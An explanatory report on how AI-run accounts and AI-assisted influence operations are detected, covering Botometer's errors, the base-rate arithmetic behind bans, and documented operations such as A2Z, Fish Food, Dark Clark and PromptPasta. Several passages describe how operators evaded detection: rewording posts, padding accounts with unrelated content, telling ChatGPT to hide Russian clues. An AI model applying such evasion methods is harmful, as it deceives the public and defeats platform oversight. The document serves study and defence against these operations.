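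People also mix their own writing with a model's. In La Cava and colleagues' data, about 2% of users at the peak had posted AI-written comments. These made up 10% to 40% of those users' comments. A forum where AI wrote 2% of the comments could therefore have no AI-run accounts. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) followed 44,936 LinkedIn authors, typically for about four months. A detector's score for AI use, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by at least 0.1 for 6,616 authors and fell by at least that much for 6,314.

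AI text may be rarest in political posts, where influence operations are most likely. Wu and colleagues found that the 20% of authors who relied most on AI wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the 20% who relied on it least. The count would also miss an operation that disguises its style well, because the detector would class its posts as human.

Counting automated accounts has the opposite problem. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. Most were long-lived and helpful, such as moderation tools. The researchers say they probably undercounted covert bots, which may delete their accounts before getting the ten votes needed for inclusion. Fortune also reported Cloudflare's finding that bots made 61.9% of requests in August 2026, but that figure is for web traffic, and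 a program that fetches pages need not have a social media account.

### How Botometer went wrong

Studies of Twitter in the 2010s often estimated the share of bots by running accounts through Botometer, the tool that later rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human, and counting those above a cut-off. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, explain why this is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible labels an account a bot if

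p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human)

where x stands for the account's features. This rule requires p(Bot), the share of bots, which is what the researchers are trying to find. Moving the cut-off has the same effect as changing p(Bot), so a researcher can get almost any answer. One of Botometer's scores assumed a share of 15%, but that number came from an earlier version of Botometer, and nobody had checked the results by hand. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, still cite a range of 9% to 15%.

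Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that had classified 9.9% of the followers of German political parties as bots in 2017. Using the same cut-off in 2019, they got 51.8%, and a more common cut-off gave 67%. They then closely inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, along with flagged accounts from other research. Among hundreds of accounts, they found none that was automated, posed as a person and served a malicious operator.

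Botometer also flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists, 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa, and the shared accounts @Reuters and @POTUS. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) notes that the tool tended to misclassify people who posted in several languages or through connected apps. Botometer did not measure knowledge, but journalists write about many subjects, so a breadth test could easily misclassify them too.

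Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, including politicians and openly labelled bots. In a simulated population with 15% bots, 41% of the accounts flagged at a cut-off from earlier research were human, and in a comparison using German politicians, 76% were. These results imply likelihood ratios of about 8 and 1.8. If only 1% of accounts were bots, fewer than 8% of flagged accounts would be bots even with the better ratio. A later version of Botometer performed better, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare accounts.

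### When signs add up

An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent within each group. Among human accounts, showing one sign must not make another more likely, and the same must hold among AI-run accounts. Otherwise, the ratio for the second sign has to come from accounts that already show the first:

LR₂ = P(second sign | first sign, AI-run) / P(second sign | first sign, human)

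Suppose 2% of people paste in chatbot answers. A style detector flags 90% of their accounts, 90% of AI-run accounts and 1% of everyone else's. A flag alone then has a ratio of about 32, and passing the quiz, under the same 2% assumption, has a ratio of 48. Multiplying the two would be a mistake, because nearly all the humans who pass the quiz are chatbot users, and the detector flags them as often as it flags AI-run accounts. The product is more than 1,500, which would give a probability of 94% at a base rate of one in a hundred. The correct combined ratio is 50, so the flag raises the probability only from 33% to 34%.

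A sign from outside the text could add much more. Suppose 20% of AI-run accounts post at every hour of the day for weeks, compared with 1% of human accounts, whether or not their owners use a chatbot. This sign would then multiply the ratio by 20 and raise the probability to about 91%. Posting frequency would be less useful because Wu and colleagues found that authors who used the most AI also posted more often.

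Agreement between detectors is weak extra evidence if they make the same mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* did not use Pangram 4 as an independent check on an open version of Pangram because the two detectors' errors were too closely related. Pew Research Center found that two Pangram models agreed on 96% of pages, but most of the pages were human-written, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

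*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) combines signs more carefully in a study of a marketplace where AI agents can post paid tasks for people. People can also post through the marketplace's programming interface, so its use did not prove that an AI was responsible. The study therefore looked for three signs of automation that manual posting could not easily explain. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different display names. Such signs are stronger evidence of automation together than alone, but an ordinary script could produce them without a language model.

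An investigator can also count a sign twice by mistake. If users report an account because it seems to know too much, the base rate among reported accounts may well be higher than one in a hundred. But an investigator who starts from that higher rate can't also multiply by the full ratio for broad knowledge, because the reports already reflect that knowledge.

### How sure a platform should be before a ban

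How much evidence a ban requires depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. A platform that wants to minimise the total harm should ban an account only if

posterior odds > harm of banning a person / harm of leaving an AI-run account

If wrongly banning one person is as bad as leaving 99 AI-run accounts in place, a ban is justified only when the odds that the account is AI-run exceed 99 to 1, a probability of 99%. If one account in a hundred is AI-run, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio above 9,801 to reach those odds. The ten-question quiz falls short even if every person answers unaided. On a platform with a million accounts, of which 10,000 are AI-run, it would flag about 8,000 AI-run accounts and 560 people. If 2% of people pasted in chatbot answers, it would flag about 16,000 people, two for every AI-run account it caught.

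A platform should therefore not ban an account for broad knowledge, or for broad knowledge plus an AI-like style. It needs evidence rarely found among people who simply use chatbots, such as many accounts being controlled from one place. It also needs to show that the account broke a rule, since many automated accounts disclose that they are automated, and most people who write with AI are not deceiving anyone about who they are.

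Human review helps only if the reviewers have new evidence. A reviewer who sees a high score and then notices the same fluent, well-informed posts that produced it has not confirmed the score. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise researchers to check flagged accounts by hand, and banning an account calls for at least as much care. But Gallwitz and Kreil warn that people who label accounts often expect far too many bots and have a narrow idea of normal behaviour.

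Milder measures need less evidence. Reddit revokes close to two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, and a wrongly revoked vote does a person little harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn has strengthened its profile verification. If a needless request for verification does a tenth as much harm as leaving an AI-run account in place, a likelihood ratio of about 10 is enough when one account in a hundred is AI-run. The quiz's ratio of 48 would justify the request, though a needless one does more harm on forums where people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

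## What exposed the operations that were taken down

OpenAI and the investigation firms Graphika and Alethea have described many influence operations that used language models. Breadth of knowledge played no part in exposing the best-documented ones. The investigators relied on operators' prompts, operators' reports to their bosses, accounts with the same creation date, and machine output published by mistake. People who simply use a chatbot rarely leave such traces.

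Many of the reports also use the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution, to rate how far an operation spread. In Category 1, the activity stays on one platform and real users hardly notice it. Category 2 covers activity on several platforms that real users ignore, or on one platform where some of them respond. In Category 3, the material reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, mainstream media publish it. OpenAI first used Category 5 in October 2026, for an operation that drew a public response from a politician.

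### Eight cases from 2024

By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including some run by hackers. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes eight that involved covert influence, spam, abusive reporting or a hoax. The company found four of the eight itself. It found three others through outside work: a Russian operation called Stop News through a Meta report, an Iranian one called Storm-2035 through a Microsoft report, and accounts in Rwanda through research at Clemson University. The hoax came to light because a post went viral.

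The Rwandan accounts praised the Rwandan Patriotic Front before the country's elections. Some posted hundreds of times an hour, and sometimes many accounts posted the same text. OpenAI also noticed that the more versions of a short post a model writes, the more alike they look, because there are only so many ways to praise a party. This similarity would have remained even if the operators had stopped repeating text. The detector for similar meaning in the TeleTwin experiments relied on the same weakness.

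The operation most like a set of AI-run accounts was A2Z, which OpenAI found through its own investigation. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake accounts, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI identified about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, which mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan but also covered financial markets, cryptocurrency, ecology, AI and the politics of several Western countries. OpenAI took this range as a possible sign of a commercial operation, not of AI. Individual accounts also seem to have had a narrower range than the network as a whole, since one X account posed as an American liberal while some French-language Facebook accounts supported the National Rally.

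After OpenAI cut off A2Z's access in June 2024, the accounts it had identified went silent for weeks. If people had been writing the posts and using the model just to polish them, they could have carried on without it. Only the company that supplies the model can run this test, and the posts alone cannot show whether people were writing them.

Of the eight cases, the hoax covered the widest range of subjects. Someone used OpenAI's models to generate replies for an X account, which argued with strangers about fantasy gaming, motorcycles and whether the world is flat. On 18 June 2024 the account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian operator who had run out of credits while arguing for Donald Trump. Posts about the message spread at least a thousand times further than the message itself. OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message, because the code was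 invalid and contained the wrong model name. The activity probably came from the United States.

Machine output, such as an error message, is one of the strongest signs that a model wrote a post, but anyone can type a fake one. In this case, the "leaked" message wrongly suggested a Russian campaign. The account's range of subjects would have been an accurate sign that a model was supplying the replies. OpenAI found no particular ideology in the replies, and the operator had mainly told the model to be argumentative.

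### What the operators typed

An AI company can see how an operator made a post, including the language of the instructions, whereas a platform sees the finished post and the account that published it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations whose users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English. In one, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", they posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising electricity prices. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade policy, and one of its users described the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. Readers on X would not have seen the prompts or this description.

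The prompts can also reveal who directs an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "No Bell", an operation that published articles on African politics. Its user mostly wrote to ChatGPT in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian, including detailed feedback on drafts. In "Fish Food", which served the Russian network Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. The shared prompt connected the accounts, though their owners could otherwise have denied any link.

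To make such a connection, investigators search the open web for text that the model generated. An exact match ties a ChatGPT account to a social media account, even if the wording is ordinary. Anthropic used the same method when it matched a post on Sputnik Africa's X account to Claude's output. The most-viewed and least-viewed of Fish Food's six tweets came from the same prompt. The most-viewed had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. The difference in views was probably due to the size of the accounts' followings.

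The most revealing evidence is often the operators' own paperwork. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI's investigators found on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. None of the posts they found under it seemed to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for generated text would have missed them.

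According to the same user's reports, the operation had at least 300 staff in one province and ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. The reports claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. They also recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the Takaichi campaign, so the platforms had found other signs of the operation without seeing any prompts.

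### What the logs leave out

An AI company can usually see only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI could not identify how Fish Food's text reached X and Telegram. The Chinese user's references to open-weight models suggest that much of the writing was done with models that no company could monitor. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* also describes a No Bell user asking ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini.

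According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of threat activity involves prompts that could be harmless or abusive depending on the context, such as requests to translate a text or build a website. The Rwandan case suggests how outside evidence can supply that context. A request for cheerful comments about a political party looks much more suspicious once researchers have found hundreds of accounts posting them.

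Operators' reports to their bosses are also unreliable about results, because staff have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI checks such claims against public evidence where it can, but outsiders cannot check the logs. OpenAI also had an interest in the debate about data centres that the two Chinese operations of June 2026 tried to influence, because it builds and uses data centres. It did not claim that the operations had created public concern about data centres. It found almost no real engagement and rated the activity Category 1.

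Platforms have information that AI companies lack. Facebook shows where a page's administrators are, and some of No Bell's supposed African news pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One page, Kenya Watchtower, used to be called Farmtown5, so its operators had probably bought an old page and renamed it. OpenAI started investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta. In 2024, Meta said that the use of AI had not affected its ability to disrupt covert operations, according to KQED. That would make sense if Meta was mainly looking at who controlled accounts and how they behaved. However, a statement from 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

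### A think tank with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. Users in Russia had asked ChatGPT, in Russian, for the posts, which promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute's website gave a street address in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The users had also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

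OpenAI's models wrote none of the articles on the site. The company checked 36 articles that the site attributed to its experts and found 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who had not known the site was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. According to a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute rejects the claim that it is not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

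The site credited an article on migration policy to Kate Howell and used a photograph of the real Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Under the breadth hypothesis, this mismatch between a person and her apparent knowledge would suggest AI, but experts at the Migration Policy Institute had written the article. One of them is named Kate Hooper, so someone may have confused the two women. The mismatch was good evidence of a false byline, but not of AI.

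Another article called Germany's coalition of socialists, liberals and greens "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the "traffic light" coalition, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker would be very unlikely to use the word, so the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic original. The word was better evidence than general knowledge, however broad, because there is hardly any innocent explanation for it.

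The operation's reach was modest. Its social media posts got few views, though its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October 2026 and described a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, the front organisation in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. According to Antoniuk, the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators seem to have controlled the center through an invented woman, Mia Clark, and mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown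 superior.

Those reports exposed work that had needed little or no AI. In one, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Because of this response, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it had given.

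That chain of events ran from a fake email to a school, a newspaper and a politician, so a detector that scored every post on X would have missed it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI to save themselves work and that "in this case it helped get them caught". OpenAI found that the Russians had falsely taken credit for some events.

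The Iranian operators relied on AI much more. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. NPR names two of the outlets, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior review. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few views or replies.

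A breadth test would have been unlikely to expose these personas. Editors expect a journalist who pitches an article on Iran to be well informed about it, and nobody expects the journalist's other articles to show ignorance of related subjects. An operator who wants to use a model's knowledge can invent a persona who would be expected to have it.

Checking whether an author exists works better than judging the articles. No Bell's articles often appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the university's library and did not find him. His photograph matched a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site. These checks did not require judging whether the 53 articles under his name were accurate or written by a model.

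### Networks found from outside

Alethea and Graphika could see only the prompts that operators published by accident. In August 2025, Alethea's *PromptPasta* described at least 400 X accounts that mostly promoted Donald Trump's administration. The name refers to "copypasta", text that people copy and paste across the internet, because a model had reworded each message so that the posts differed slightly. The rewording made it harder to trace the wider network, and Alethea's software found signs of coordination mainly in account details and posting behaviour.

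Most of the accounts were created in same-day batches, on days when no major event would explain a rush of new users. They used stolen photographs and stock images, and in a few cases two accounts had the same picture. They posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, and almost entirely on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. A model can post at any hour, so this timetable may reflect the operators' working day or an attempt to imitate American users. Paid work seems the better explanation, because ordinary people also use social media on weekends.

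Alethea found at least one apparent error message from a model among the network's posts. Its researchers tried several chatbots, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly the same text when a prompt might have violated its rules. They treated this as suggestive but not conclusive. The network had averaged 390 posts a day over the previous 90 days, or about 35,000 in all. If only one of those posts contained a visible error, the rate would be far lower than in the fox8 botnet, where about one in a hundred recent tweets revealed the use of AI.

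The accounts' knowledge was unimpressive. They misspelled the first name of Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary they were praising, and used the hashtag #Trump2021. Some treated a bill on voter registration as though it concerned transgender athletes. Their opinions were also inconsistent, and one account both praised and attacked the television presenter Rachel Maddow. In July 2025, after the Justice Department said it would not release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein investigation, a group of about 140 accounts split between defending the decision and condemning it. Alethea thinks the models were following the wider online discussion instead of a fixed script. The split alone would be weak evidence, because many real Trump supporters were angry about the decision, but it is stronger evidence among accounts that already shared creation dates and behaviour.

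Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 Telegram accounts that posed as ordinary people, such as Americans living near the southern border, and promoted pro-Russian views. Some published the AI prompt along with the reply. Graphika also found that accounts shared profile pictures, used similar phrasing and changed their profiles at the same time.

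The accounts' most visible fault was that they commented on their usual political subjects under unrelated posts. In December 2024, a channel about migration posted a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den. Within minutes, the network had added 28 comments, many of them indignant about American policy and some about Ukraine. Under an advertisement for skincare products, it left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and US immigration. Channel members complained about bots, and administrators deleted comments and banned accounts.

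These members seem to have recognised the accounts because their comments fitted the conversation so badly. This is almost the opposite of showing broad knowledge. The model could presumably have discussed the Grinch or skincare well, but the prompts made it talk about politics whatever the post was about. An operator who let the model respond naturally would avoid these off-topic comments, but might reveal more of the model's breadth of knowledge.

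Journalists can also find evidence unrelated to accounts. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 on The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site that it linked to a super PAC (a type of US political fundraising group) associated with OpenAI. Bots from the site asked real people for quotes under invented reporters' names. A scan of all 94 of the site's articles classified 69% as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's publicly accessible code was stronger evidence of how it operated, because the code revealed the system that produced the articles.

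### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases, with each operation's Breakout rating where the investigators gave one. The investigators did not use breadth of knowledge to find any of these operations.

| Operation | Who found it, and how | Use of AI | Reach | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, 2024 | OpenAI, from Meta's report | Articles, comments, images | 3 | News, culture, criticism of Ukraine |
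| A2Z, 2024 | OpenAI, internal investigation | Personas, analysis, replies | 2 | Azerbaijan and many others |
| Storm-2035, 2024 | OpenAI, from Microsoft's report | Articles and comments | 2 | US election, Gaza, Scotland, beauty |
| Rwandan accounts, 2024 | Clemson, then OpenAI | Batches of tweets | 2 | One party's record |
| OrdinAIry People, 2024 | Graphika: published prompts, shared pictures, misplaced replies | Personas and replies | Not rated; members objected | A fixed set of political grievances |
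| PromptPasta, 2025 | Alethea: creation dates, pictures, timing | Reworded replies | Not rated | US politics |
| No Bell, 2026 | OpenAI, from Meta's lead | Articles and posts | 4 | African politics, Ukraine |
| Fish Food, 2026 | OpenAI: prompts matched to posts | Posts and translations | 3 | Praise of Russia, criticism of the West |
| Chinese "cyber special operations", 2026 | OpenAI: refused plan, status reports | Editing reports | Little visible engagement | Takaichi and Chinese dissidents |
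| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, 2026 | OpenAI: Chinese prompts, work reports | Comments, cartoons, reports | 1 | Energy prices, tariffs, dissidents |
| Burke Institute, 2026 | OpenAI: Russian prompts, then copied articles | Promotional posts | 3 | Geopolitics |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | OpenAI: reports to a superior | Reports, some forgeries | 5 | Ukraine, Latin American politics |
| Bogus Bylines, 2026 | OpenAI: prompts, articles and pitches | Editing, pitches, comments | Nearly 100 articles | US-Iran war, US politics |

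Writing style was mostly supporting evidence in these cases. OpenAI named one China-linked operation "Nine—emdash line" partly after the dashes in its posts, but OpenAI also knew its own models had generated the text.

The operations that spread furthest used other people's outlets. OpenAI also gave Category 4 to "Sponsored Discontent", a Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them. By contrast, when Storm-2035 returned in 2025, OpenAI found that its typical tweets had between 150 and 350 views and no likes. In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that operators who could generate content still struggled to get it in front of people in a credible way.

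The ratings are less precise than they look. Category 4 means that a news outlet published something, regardless of how many people read it. Stop News was rated Category 3 partly because a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and other local organisations had published partnerships with its websites. OpenAI could not tell how the partnerships came about or whether the partners had received sustained outreach. In another Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", the network had written many of the comments on its own posts, so OpenAI warned that the 25,000 likes on its two TikTok videos might not be real either.

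### The operations that nobody caught

These operations were all caught, so they are a poor sample of influence operations in general. Suppose 20 of 100 operations accidentally publish a prompt or an error message, and investigators catch half of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80. Of the 14 operations caught, 10 (71%) would have published a prompt or error message. A reader of the 14 reports would think that most operations make this mistake, when only a fifth do.

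In general, if a share s of operations show a sign, and investigators catch a share a of those that show it and a share b of those that don't, the share of published cases with the sign is

sa / ( sa + (1 − s)b )

This equals s only when a and b are equal, meaning the sign makes no difference to whether an operation is caught. Carelessness almost certainly does make a difference. The same problem affects estimates of which models operators use, because OpenAI can find operators who use ChatGPT but not those who run an open model on their own machines. Reports from AI companies will therefore include few operations that run open models this way, even if they are common.

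The published cases also can't show how often a sign fails to reveal an operation, because undetected operations are not in the sample. Occasionally one becomes known for another reason. The r/ChangeMyView experiment became known because the researchers told the moderators about it, which a covert operator would not do.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have not seen by sampling a population twice and counting the animals that appear in both samples. By the same method, if two investigators working independently found 20 and 15 operations, with 5 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. But investigators of influence operations share leads, as Meta, Microsoft and Clemson did with OpenAI, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Operations that are hard for one company to find are probably hard for the others too, which lowers the estimate further.

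Low reach among the published cases is just as hard to interpret. An operation may have a small audience because AI-run accounts attract few followers, or because a company stopped it early. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an Israeli firm's posts about India's elections less than 24 hours after they began, so nobody can know how many people they would have reached.

The selection effect also limits what we can learn from these cases about breadth of knowledge. Investigators won't report a sign they never test for, however common it is, and AI companies that can read the prompts don't need to test for breadth. Companies may also keep quiet about signs that still work. The published reports don't mention breadth, which is good evidence that investigators have managed without it but doesn't tell us much about whether it would work.

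OpenAI could test breadth of knowledge as a sign of AI more directly than outsiders can. For an operation such as A2Z, the company knows which posts its models wrote and which accounts published them, including ordinary-looking posts that no outsider would connect to the network. Specialists could then grade the accounts' knowledge, as they could for the released r/ChangeMyView comments. The result would describe only operations that OpenAI had caught, but it would be the first measurement of broad knowledge in accounts from a real campaign.

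## How operators and platforms have changed their methods

Most evidence of how operators have changed comes from detected operations, so it may lag behind what the best-hidden ones do now. Operators also tend to keep old methods when they add new ones, so a list of cases makes the changes look more orderly than they were.

### From copied messages to reworded ones

By August 2025, PromptPasta was rewording its replies on X instead of copying them. Operators have also reworded whole articles. The EU's diplomatic service describes one such network, Falsos Amigos, in its annual report on foreign information manipulation (EEAS, 2026). The network's websites, about twelve in all, presented themselves as independent outlets, but investigators linked them to Chinese state media. The operators used AI to paraphrase and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN for each site's readers. Error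 messages and prompts appeared on the sites, and the file names of several site icons contained the prompts used to generate them.

Operators also still copy text. Ichikawa and colleagues (2026) found hundreds of thousands of accounts on X that posted mostly repeated texts. Rewording can leave a pattern too, and EEAS found that AI-written messages followed nearly identical templates across languages.

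### Fewer posts and more humanlike accounts

The evidence only partly supports the idea that operators have swapped many crude accounts for a few good ones. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a 2026 study by the US government contractor Two Six Technologies, compares accounts on X over three years. The company trained machine-learning models to find accounts that share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material, claim no government link, and either post automatically or misrepresent who runs them. On average, 86% of the accounts the models flagged fit this description, and the models found 83% of all the accounts that did.

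| What Two Six measured | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Number of posts | Fell by half |
| Length of original posts | No significant change |
| Active accounts | Between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country throughout |
| Share of original posts with images | More than quadrupled (pro-Russian), doubled (pro-Chinese) |
| Median number of languages, pro-Russian accounts | Rose from two to six |
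| Posting speed | Slower for both |
| Long daily silences, as if the user slept | In more pro-Russian accounts |

The accounts became quieter and more humanlike, but their number did not fall. Two Six thinks operators are reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of having AI agents create new ones. One account from 2024 that presented itself as American later shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister.

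The rise from two languages to six is a kind of breadth, and few people write in six languages. However, only 10% of all these accounts' posts in 2026 contained original content, so some of the six languages may come from posts they shared. Two Six thinks the operators probably used AI translation.

Most of the accounts had hardly any audience. The typical one got a single like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 responses per post, though some of these came from other accounts in the network.

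Two Six, a contractor, published this work itself as a blog post, with the full report available on request, so outsiders can't easily check how its models classify accounts. The models also rely partly on signs of automated behaviour. If operators learned to hide those signs, their best accounts would drop out of the sample, and the real change would be larger than the measured one. Two Six also left out accounts that discuss only another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China, so the data would miss a fake American roofer who comments on everything except those countries.

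The European External Action Service (EEAS) recorded 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 the year before. It concluded that operators "prioritise quantity over quality" and use AI to publish a steady stream of material, much of it poor and with little response from real users.

Both could be right, because EEAS counted incidents involving websites and videos as well as social media accounts. Operators may have moved their high-volume publishing to websites. Portal Kombat, a pro-Russian network, published around 10,000 articles a day across 101 sites in 2025. EEAS suspects that the network wants AI companies to train their language models on these articles so that chatbots will repeat its claims. If so, it has little need to seem human.

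The growth in AI incidents is also less certain than the figures suggest. EEAS warns that its sample is selective and reflects what its staff chose to monitor, and analysts will find more AI if they look harder for it.

### Invented journalists and hired people

Some operators now put more effort into articles than into comments. Stop News was already publishing articles in 2024, but operators have since gone further in giving articles a respectable source. In 2025, Storm-1516, which EEAS describes as aligned with Russia, set up five networks with a total of 453 websites, most often fictional news outlets. No Bell and Bogus Bylines invented journalists and placed their work in outlets that other people ran.

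There is less evidence that operators are turning to real people who don't know who employs them. Dark Clark is the one well-documented case. Storm-1516 came to rely on paid influencers in 2025, having previously used Telegram channels, and it began to publish outside contributions on its sites. But EEAS does not say that any of these people were deceived about who was paying them.

If unwitting recruits do become common, signs in the text will do little to identify them. A recruit has a real past, a real style and an ordinary person's gaps in knowledge, and the deception concerns who commissioned the work.

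Operators can also hire accounts. EEAS found one network on X that boosted posts from both a pro-Russian and a pro-Chinese operation, and concluded that different clients can hire the same network.

### AI replies for sale

Businesses can buy a similar service openly. In 2024, the tool ReplyGuy was advertised as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit", according to 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*. It found relevant conversations and used its own pool of accounts to mention the client's product in them. Reddit said this broke its rules, and it had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator had given as examples.

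Earlier, clients mostly wanted to appear in Google's results. By 2026, they also wanted chatbots to recommend them, since chatbots often cite Reddit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a company called RedRover offering "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts".

Koebler's main case is r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been covertly posting there to influence chatbots' answers. Some peptides have had little testing, and the moderators feared that teenagers would buy them because of planted advice. After other measures failed, they confined both subjects to weekly threads, which also restricted honest discussion. It isn't clear how much of the promotion came from AI. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are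 Hijacking What AI Tells You* notes that some posts for brands are written by paid humans.

The accounts that moderators catch tend to reveal themselves by posting about too few subjects. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes one that answered a question on r/SkincareAddiction by recommending a different facial spray. It had similarly praised that spray in other threads, including some about unrelated products. The Verge could not establish whether a company, a marketing firm or a bot was behind it. On r/indieheads, a music forum, moderators found four accounts in a week that they believed belonged to record labels. These had posted about their own labels' artists "and nothing else". A moderator of r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, said he usually spots such accounts by an agenda that normal posters lack.

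An operator can make an account's narrow history look broader by adding a few unrelated posts. GreenFlux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* describes several young accounts that posted cat pictures and British memes until they had built up a reputation, then praised the same software product. The evidence is weak because it comes from one blogger, who noticed the pattern, had ChatGPT analyse part of it and could not show who or what wrote the posts. If the blogger is right, the unrelated posts gave the accounts a wider range of topics without requiring any knowledge.

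Detailed knowledge has also started to arouse suspicion in at least one forum. Members of r/SkincareAddiction like to explain new research to one another, but The Verge reports that even a long, careful breakdown of a study may now look like covert promotion there. That suspicion is most likely to hurt the enthusiasts who made the forum useful.

### Has any operator limited what its personas know?

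No published investigation appears to describe an operator who hid an account's breadth of knowledge. The nearest case is that of the Burke Institute's promoters, who told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. That instruction concerned their nationality, and the posts could still be as well informed as before. Westwood built an agent for research that refused to recite the US Constitution, which shows that a prepared operator could also hide what an account knows.

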